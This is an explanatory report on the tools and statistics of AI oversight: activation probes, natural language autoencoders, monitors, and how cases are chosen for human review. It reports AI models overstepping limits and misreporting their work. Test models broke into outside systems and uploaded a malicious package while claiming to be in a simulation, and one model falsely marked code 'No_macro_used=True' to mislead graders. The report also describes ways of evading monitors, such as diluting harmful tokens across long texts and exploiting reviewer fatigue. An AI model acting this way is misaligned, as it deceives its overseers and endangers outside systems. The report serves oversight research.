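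Outsiders can already do part of this work. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code that calculates the score. But outsiders need full chains of thought to use these properly. The December 2025 comparison left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because the companies shared only summaries. Developers could give trusted evaluators the full text without publishing it, which would avoid most of the pressure to make the chains look good for the public.

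## Whether a model's internal activations can be translated for human readers

Even when a model leaves its reasoning out of the text, its developer can record the activations it computes on the way to an answer. A reviewer needs a tool to turn this recording into a readable form, and researchers have four main ones. A linear probe gives one score, a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features, an activation oracle answers a question, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description.

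### Probes are cheap but answer one fixed question

Developers train probes on activations from texts they have already labelled, for example as cyberattacks or ordinary requests. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token. It then averages over the text:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens, and w is the list of weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for further review.

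The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes need about a millionth of the computation that medium-sized language models do.

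Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long texts, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token request with 50 harmful tokens averages 4.5, so the probe flags it. If an attacker hides the same 50 tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average falls to about −0.95 and the probe doesn't flag it. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage, but these didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences.

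A newer probe from the company Reflection AI scores every token as the model reads and writes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. When 64 people used the model at once, the probe slowed the model's output by 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor. AI models labeled the probe's training data, and the probe may have an advantage if the test labels share those models' quirks.

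A reviewer who gets an alert from this probe learns where the suspicious passage is, but not why it is suspicious. To detect a different problem, such as a model lying about its results, the developer would need to label another set of examples and train another probe.

### Lists of features and answers to questions

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of features, each a pattern of numbers, and rebuilds every activation by adding up only a few of them. A person or an AI model then names each feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. For one token, a reader might get the labels "Texas", "state capitals" and "geography quiz".

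These labels can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately, whether or not the features mean anything to a person. A label can also fit the examples by naming something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger. For instance, a feature labelled "legal documents" might respond to very long sentences.

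Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature and watching the output. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature, which researchers found using a related tool, became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have had this effect. But the analysis takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

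Sparse autoencoder features can also be useful when nobody reads them. Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, says the Japanese firm Rakuten uses probes on these features to detect personal data. Goodfire also says probes cost 10 to 500 times less than language models of comparable accuracy.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, such as questions about a model's hidden instructions and exercises in guessing neighbouring words. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for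 the best earlier tool that examined the models' internals.

That is impressive for a tool that had not been trained on activations from such models, but it still failed four times out of five. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a simpler test, in which an oracle had to predict from the activations whether a model was about to answer A or B. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists several problems with the tool, including invented details, vague answers and the lack of any way to verify that an answer is faithful.

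### From numbers to English and back

An oracle's user has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder needs no question because its only input is the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. The other, the reconstructor, is meant to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

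Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. If the verbalizer leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it and the loss rises. Researchers can use this loss to train the pair without knowing the correct description of any activation.

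They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average activation gives a loss of 1 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.3, the fraction of variation recovered is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so translating the activations into English and back lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

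The loss does not require English, because any code that both copies understood would work as well. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a snippet of text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This warm start alone brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training, a penalty for drifting from the summaries' style kept the text readable.

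Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The verbalizer first learned from another model's guesses what a description of a model's thinking should sound like, and the researchers acknowledge that this warm start introduces unknown biases.

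### What the translations revealed about Claude

The most convincing case involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The researchers translated activations from five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. These examples are strong evidence because anyone can inspect them without the autoencoder.

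The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what a model does. For the couplet that Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit", they edited the description of the activation at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one resulting activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

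Adding "mouse" to an activation might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment partly avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activation in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random adjustment. Šekrst and Geld reply that the adjustment may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can produce a message the model responds to, but not that the original description captured what the model believed.

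Anthropic mainly uses the method to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers translated activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens, and an automatic grader looked for signs of suspicion in the descriptions. It found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never expressed any suspicion in words. Anthropic reports that the figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

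Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that the grader's judgments of descriptions are close to people's, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions are true. The researchers got better evidence by making the test prompts more realistic, after which the measured suspicion stayed the same or fell. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation would change in the same way if it recorded only how artificial a prompt looked.

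The measure can also miss suspicion that is there. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion more often than the translations showed it. Suppose the suspicion is visible at 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response. The chance that a sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 20/5,000)^50 ≈ 18%

Sampling can't fully explain the omission, because the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to where it was stated. So a translation with nothing suspicious in it isn't enough for a reviewer to clear the model.

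### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

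An AI agent tried to identify the common cause of this model's odd behaviour. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at a 12% success rate would have a 92% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to work out which reports were correct.

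The result also depended on which layer the researchers translated. They chose one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about individual biases but not the scoring systems behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The autoencoder's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search all of the data, it mostly looked in the later stages, and the autoencoder raised its success rate. The autoencoder gave no advantage when the agent could search only the early data, where an ordinary search found the documents about the invented study.

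### How a false description can pass the test

The false details that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in the descriptions were usually related to the text. For a text about Korean history, a description might correctly identify the dynasty and then name a king the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any single claim was true.

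In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions of activations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these descriptions lacked support in the source text or contradicted it. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because a claim about what a model expects to come next needn't have support in the text so far. Others were plainly wrong. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

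The same descriptions contained a lot of information. An AI model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can be both informative and inaccurate because the reconstructor can find the right activation with only enough clues to identify it. Similarly, another singer's name may help someone guess that a text is about a singer.

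Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading text. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "penalised" and "rewarded", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Reconstruction would be just as good, but a person would misunderstand every description that used either word. The proof shows only that this could happen. In Denamganaï's experiments, such private conventions didn't explain why readers learned so little from the descriptions.

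Longer training may not solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's method on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that some useful information, including hints of how a model had solved a maths problem, appeared early in training and later faded.

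Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Doing this only for a short period at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little added vagueness.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and is described only as horizontal. This rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't reduce the ordinary loss. In their version, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation. The description now helps it sharpen the copy, so the description is rewarded. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, though it didn't eliminate them.

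### Whether the text explains a decision

A reviewer who has the transcript can catch many false details in a translation, but doesn't need the translation to learn what the transcript contains. In Denamganaï's experiments, AI readers had to pick the true account of a conversation from among false ones that differed from it in one or two details. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect score, readers given the translations scored 12% to 25%, while readers given the transcript scored 92% to 100%.

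Translations would be more useful if they revealed causes that the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, and reran each question without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered, but the verbalizers' translations never mentioned the hint.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Would this change your answer?*, using a system called CHIVE. It looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma said in 26 of 30 attempts that a short function named randomNum returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one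 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues then had AI models predict whether edits would change an answer. Some had only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. They sometimes revealed something relevant, but led to wrong predictions often enough to cancel the gain. An explicit cause appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

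This evidence is the most relevant to anyone reviewing a single decision, and it is discouraging. The main tests used open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, so translations of larger Claude models might do better. Success on older benchmarks wouldn't be enough to show that they do. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that verbalization methods can pass several of these benchmarks without any access to the internals of the model they describe.

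### Five million tokens for one transcript

Anthropic's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at one layer, therefore produces

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens

That is about 3.75 million words. Reading them at 238 words a minute would take roughly 260 hours, or 44 days for a reviewer who reads six hours a day. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for full coverage at about this length.

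Bazzani and Mossing reduced the volume by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and translating the average. This works if the information is present throughout the window. When a model invented a licence record, for example, larger windows made descriptions of the invented passage more likely to reveal the invention, until the window extended beyond the passage. But a secret word that showed up mainly at one token became harder to recover with every increase in window size.

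The table compares reading times for a 10,000-token transcript. The lengths of the oracle's answers and of the feature labels are assumptions.

| What the reviewer reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 1 | seconds |
| Ten answers from an oracle, 50 words each | 500 | 2 minutes |
| Descriptions of 50 sampled tokens | 18,750 | 79 minutes |
| One description for every 64 tokens | 58,900 | 4 hours |
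| 15 feature labels of five words for every token | 750,000 | 53 hours |
| A description of every token | 3,750,000 | 260 hours |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, describes the Jacobian lens, a readout that takes less computation. The lens uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the words an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". Reading the top five words for every token of the same transcript would take three and a half hours. The lens doesn't need a second language model, but it mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and the reader has to guess how the words are connected.

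### Letting AI do the interpreting

AI models could read the translations instead of people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that agents could search, group and summarise translations of many activations. This suits the method because the themes of its translations are more reliable than the details. But a summary of false translations may be more misleading than the originals, because it removes contradictions that might have helped a reader notice the errors.

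Researchers are also automating the experiments. A CHIVE investigation includes 5 to 15 edits and costs one or two dollars, though cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that. At the full price, investigating the 1,000 or so sessions that OpenAI's monitor flagged would cost at most $2,000. Investigating all of the estimated 133,000 daily sessions would cost $133,000 to $266,000 a day. Long agent sessions would probably cost more than the ordinary chats CHIVE has mostly investigated.

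Automated searches for better tools have had mixed results. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, to search for new probe designs, and found one that outperformed the standard kinds. Karvonen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve the prompts and settings for their three interpretability tools, but none of the tools became useful for predicting behaviour.

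Training models on the results of CHIVE's experiments was more successful. The models became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own answers, including on a kind of test they hadn't been trained on. Training them to explain the causes in open-ended text gave weaker and mixed results. For now, AI can run experiments on a model's behaviour more reliably than it can describe what the model's activations mean.

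### What would justify relying on a translation

In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The transcript shows that the line was false. Translations of the model's activations suggested that it was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, which could matter a great deal in deciding whether to keep using the model.

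A reviewer could test this by running the task perhaps 30 times as written and 30 times with every sign of a grader removed. If the false line appeared in 25 of the runs with those signs and two of the runs without them, that would be good evidence that the prospect of grading caused it. A careful reviewer would also try an unrelated edit of similar size, in case any change to the prompt had the same effect. The reviewer would get the idea for the experiment from the translation but base the decision on the result.

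Some decisions can't be rerun, perhaps because nobody kept the files the agent worked on. Before relying on a translation alone in such cases, an organisation would need a study of several hundred decisions by the same model on the same kind of work, using reruns to establish their causes. Human reviewers would see the transcript, either alone or with the translation, and try to pick the true cause from among close alternatives. The study should include cases where the suspected motive was absent, to measure how often translations lead to false accusations.

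To be useful for oversight, a translation of a model's activations would have to make reviewers more accurate than they are with the transcript alone, and keep their error rate low enough for the decisions at stake. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reviewers' conclusions are wrong, an organisation would need to check 299 conclusions and find no errors, or check 473 and find only one. None of the published tests comes close to this standard.

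A new model would need a new study, because each autoencoder learns to describe one model. The organisation would also have to decide which layer and tokens to examine before anyone reads the descriptions. Reviewers who can keep trying layers until a description mentions deception will probably find one that does, whatever the model was doing.

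## How cases are chosen for human review and what is missed

Concepts, written reasoning and translated activations help only if a person reviews the case. When people can review one decision in a thousand, the mistakes they catch depend heavily on how the organisation chooses which decisions to review. It can choose them at random, by rules about what is at stake, by how unsure the system is, or by a monitor's flags.

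| How cases are chosen | Failures people are likely to see | Failures they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common ones of any kind, including ones nobody expected | Rare ones |
| Rules about stakes or reversibility | Mistakes in actions that someone listed as dangerous | Harm done through ordinary-looking steps |
| The system's own uncertainty | Mistakes on cases the system found hard | Confident mistakes and deliberate misconduct |
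| A monitor's flags | Rare misconduct that the monitor recognises | Misconduct that looks innocent to the monitor |

### Why random samples miss rare failures

As with comprehension audits, if a share p of decisions is bad, n random reviews include none of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers need

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

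n ≈ 3 / p

If a benefits office's AI gets the date wrong in 2% of letters, a random sample of 150 will probably include an example. For the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, reviewers need to read 300,000. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 people reviewing six hours a day, 220 days a year. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad cases they open, they need to read twice as many decisions.

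If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen cases and find no bad decisions, the true rate of bad decisions is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A million decisions could still include up to 3,000 bad ones.

Random samples are still worth reviewing because nobody has to guess in advance what will go wrong. They also give an unbiased estimate of how common a failure is. Flagged cases can't provide that estimate, since a rise in flags may only mean that the monitor has changed.

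### Rules about what is at stake

Many agent systems stop and ask a person before certain actions, such as deleting files or changing a live website. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used 125 coding-agent actions, picked mostly because they were hard to judge, to test an automated guard that decides when to ask. The actions show how a simple rule can stop harmless commands and miss harmful ones. A rule against forced deletion would stop an agent from clearing a folder of downloaded packages, which it can download again in a minute. The same rule could miss a destructive command that the agent had encoded as what looked like random characters.

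It is also hard to agree on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but any organisation that writes rules for human review has to decide which actions are risky.

One way to decide when a guard should ask a person about an action is to set a penalty for each kind of mistake. Turan set 1 point for interrupting a person and 50 for letting through an action that nobody should ever allow. If an action is either harmless or catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe is q, letting it through adds 50q points on average. Asking adds 1 point, so the guard should ask whenever q is above 2%. Few of the hard actions were that clearly safe, and the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about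 almost everything. Turan chose the penalties, and a guard using a smaller one for catastrophes would let more actions through.

An advantage of rules over more sophisticated methods is that an agent can't argue with them. If every upload to a public site needs approval, the agent needs it however good its reasons sound. Rules work best for actions whose harm is visible in the action itself. They do little about a misleading summary, because its importance depends on how someone later uses it, as Relins and Birks pointed out.

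### When asking more often makes oversight worse

Asking a person about everything is safest only if the person is as careful on the hundredth request as on the first. Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After ℓ reviews, the chance that this reviewer stops a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue sets in. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests and then gets two percentage points worse with each one. By the 65th, they stop only one dangerous action in five.

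| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions helps at first, because a guard that escalates very few lets dangerous ones through without human review. Beyond the best share, most of the extra escalated actions are harmless, and they take up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. With C at 25, a reviewer's average reliability is about 65% when they see 80 of the 125 actions and about 48% when they see all 125.

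This result comes from a simulated reviewer that never takes a break, not from a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the harm from over-escalation follows from that assumption. If real people tire more slowly, the best share of actions to escalate would be higher, and with little enough fatigue it would be 100%. Many dangerous actions get through partly because the set was deliberately difficult. The table is not a sound basis for setting an escalation rate, but the result is a good reason to measure fatigue in real reviewers, which Turan proposes as the next step.

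An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer tires, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack always fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless ones. By about 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy. The comparison assumes that the guard escalates the malicious action in both cases, which a more selective guard is less likely to do.

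### Sending people the cases the system is unsure about

An organisation can keep the load down by asking the system how confident it is and reviewing only the doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried this on 750 audits of hospital records. Sixteen AI systems answered questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave their confidence as a percentage. Answers above a threshold stood, and the rest were meant for a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

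reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target accuracy of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The difference came from how well each model's stated confidence tracked its mistakes. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing.

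A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would therefore have missed a difference of a third in the review work. The exact percentages are less dependable, because some systems use only a few confidence levels and the threshold can't be set finely. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

No clinicians reviewed cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which is generous given how people performed in the experiments on visible steps. They also calculated the minimum share of reviewed cases that would have to end up right for each system to meet the target, which was 68% with Sonnet 5 and 80% with GPT-5.4. A system that is poor at identifying its own mistakes therefore needs more reviewers and more accurate ones.

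This method's main weakness is that it misses wrong answers given with high confidence. The published figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped review were wrong, so about 11 in every 100 audits would contain a wrong answer that no person looked at. Even in the half of cases where each system was most confident, between 16% and 26% of the answers were wrong.

Agents that do long tasks may give even less warning. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of them, and no response to a flag fixed the problem. People who waited for a sign of doubt would therefore have missed most of the failures, although nobody had asked these agents for a confidence score, which might have revealed more. Wang and colleagues also found that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught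 most of the failures, which supports using monitors.

A model that misbehaves on purpose is a harder case, because it has no reason to report low confidence.

### A million transcripts with ten bad ones

A monitor searches for the problem directly. Suppose that ten of a million transcripts contain serious misconduct. The monitor has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the bad transcripts, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless ones it flags. People then receive

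- 10 × 0.9 = 9 bad transcripts;
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

Reviewing these 1,009 transcripts takes 84 hours at five minutes each. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.01 bad transcripts on average, so the monitor lets reviewers find about 900 times as many bad transcripts in the same time.

Even so, more than 99% of the transcripts reviewers open are harmless. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a thousand, but harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and an organisation doesn't want reviewers to learn that habit.

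Developers therefore add a second filter, as OpenAI does. Suppose it keeps 80% of the flagged transcripts that are bad and 10% of those that are harmless.

| | Monitor only | Monitor and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts that reach people | 9 | 7.2 |
| Harmless transcripts that reach people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of opened transcripts that are bad | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 84 hours | 9 hours |
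| Bad transcripts that nobody opens | 1 | 2.8 |

The filter saves 75 hours and loses about two more of the ten bad cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the saved time is used. If the reviewers spend all 84 hours on the remaining 107 transcripts, they have 47 minutes for each one. To make up for the lost cases, they would have to recognise a quarter more of the bad transcripts they open, for example 75% instead of 60%, which seems achievable with nine times as long to read each one. If the organisation cuts the reviewers' hours instead, oversight costs less but catches fewer bad cases.

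Loosening the monitor doesn't recover the bad transcripts that the second filter discards. Suppose the monitor flagged 1% of harmless transcripts and caught all ten bad ones. The second filter would then pass on eight bad transcripts and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have as much work as with the stricter monitor and no second filter, but they would see one fewer bad transcript.

In practice, nobody knows that there are ten bad transcripts. The one that the monitor missed is among about 999,000 that it didn't flag, and reviewers would have to read 95% of those to have a 95% chance of finding it. Reading transcripts that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If there is a 50% chance that the missed one is among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, reviewers who read 1,000 of those would find it 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they read 1,000 chosen at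 random from all the unflagged transcripts. Neither method gives a usable estimate of recall for misconduct this rare, so developers test their monitors on attacks they have staged.

### How Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet. To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought a model could have got online. It disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

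Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 770,000 hours to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs. A reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have had to read about a third of the 481 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these runs, so a filter was the only realistic option. Finding the known incidents again is a reasonable check that the filter worked. But a scan for web addresses can only find misconduct that leaves one in the transcript. If a model had sabotaged its work inside a closed environment, the scan would probably never have passed the transcript to Claude.

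Anthropic also tested several newer monitors by replaying the three incidents it had studied in depth. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. One monitor, which read this reasoning after the session, accepted the claim and would have missed the incident, although it caught the other two. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

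In this incident, the monitor did worse because it could read the agent's steps. A rule requiring a person to approve anything an agent publishes would have stopped the upload regardless of what the model had written. This is a good reason to use rules and monitors together, and to have at least one monitor judge the agent's actions without reading the agent's explanation of them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their monitoring

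*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that outsiders can't tell how many bad cases reach a person at either company. The study covers monitoring of finished sessions and identifies no other company that had published anything on the subject.

Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff write to include harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer after the later filters. In the example above, that would mean publishing the 90% but not the 72%. OpenAI's evidence is its March comparison with sessions that employees had reported, and those sessions may include only obvious cases.

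GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- report the share of those that the reviewers then escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

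The first three belong together because the losses multiply. If a company monitors 95% of its traffic, 72% of the attacks in that traffic reach a person, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the company responds to

0.95 × 0.72 × 0.75 ≈ 51%

of attacks. None of the three figures would look alarming alone.

Even insiders can easily overestimate how much a monitoring system covers. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026), Rein and Kaufman found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered in July. OpenAI has since widened that coverage.

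The recommendation on timing should cover how long it takes to stop a run as well as how long it takes to detect a problem, because detection time alone can make a slow response look fast. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to OpenAI's report of an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

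Realism is the hardest of the five to check. A developer could fill a test set with transcripts in which the model writes out its plan, and the monitor would do well on them. The Mythos 5 transcript is an example of a harder attack. A larger test set wouldn't solve this. If 90 of 100 synthetic attacks reach a person, the true share for attacks of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Testing 1,000 attacks would make that range much narrower but would provide no more information about other kinds of attack.

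### Figures that would show whether the right cases reach people

Companies could publish a few numbers that GovAI's list leaves out. The most useful would be what reviewers found in random samples of unflagged transcripts, along with the sample size. A report that reviewers found no problems means little without the sample size, because finding none in 100,000 transcripts rules out much lower problem rates than finding none in 1,000.

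Reid and colleagues would have organisations track review times and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. These figures would be more informative if a company split them by hour of the shift. If the catch rate falls through the shift, the company should send reviewers fewer cases or hire more reviewers. The hourly figures would also replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one.

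For every serious incident that comes to light some other way, such as through a complaint from an outside company, the developer could report which step of its own process missed it. Perhaps nobody was monitoring that system, the monitor didn't flag the transcript, a later filter dropped it, or a reviewer dismissed it. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a single detection rate doesn't show which one occurred. Real incidents are also the best check on whether the synthetic attacks were realistic.

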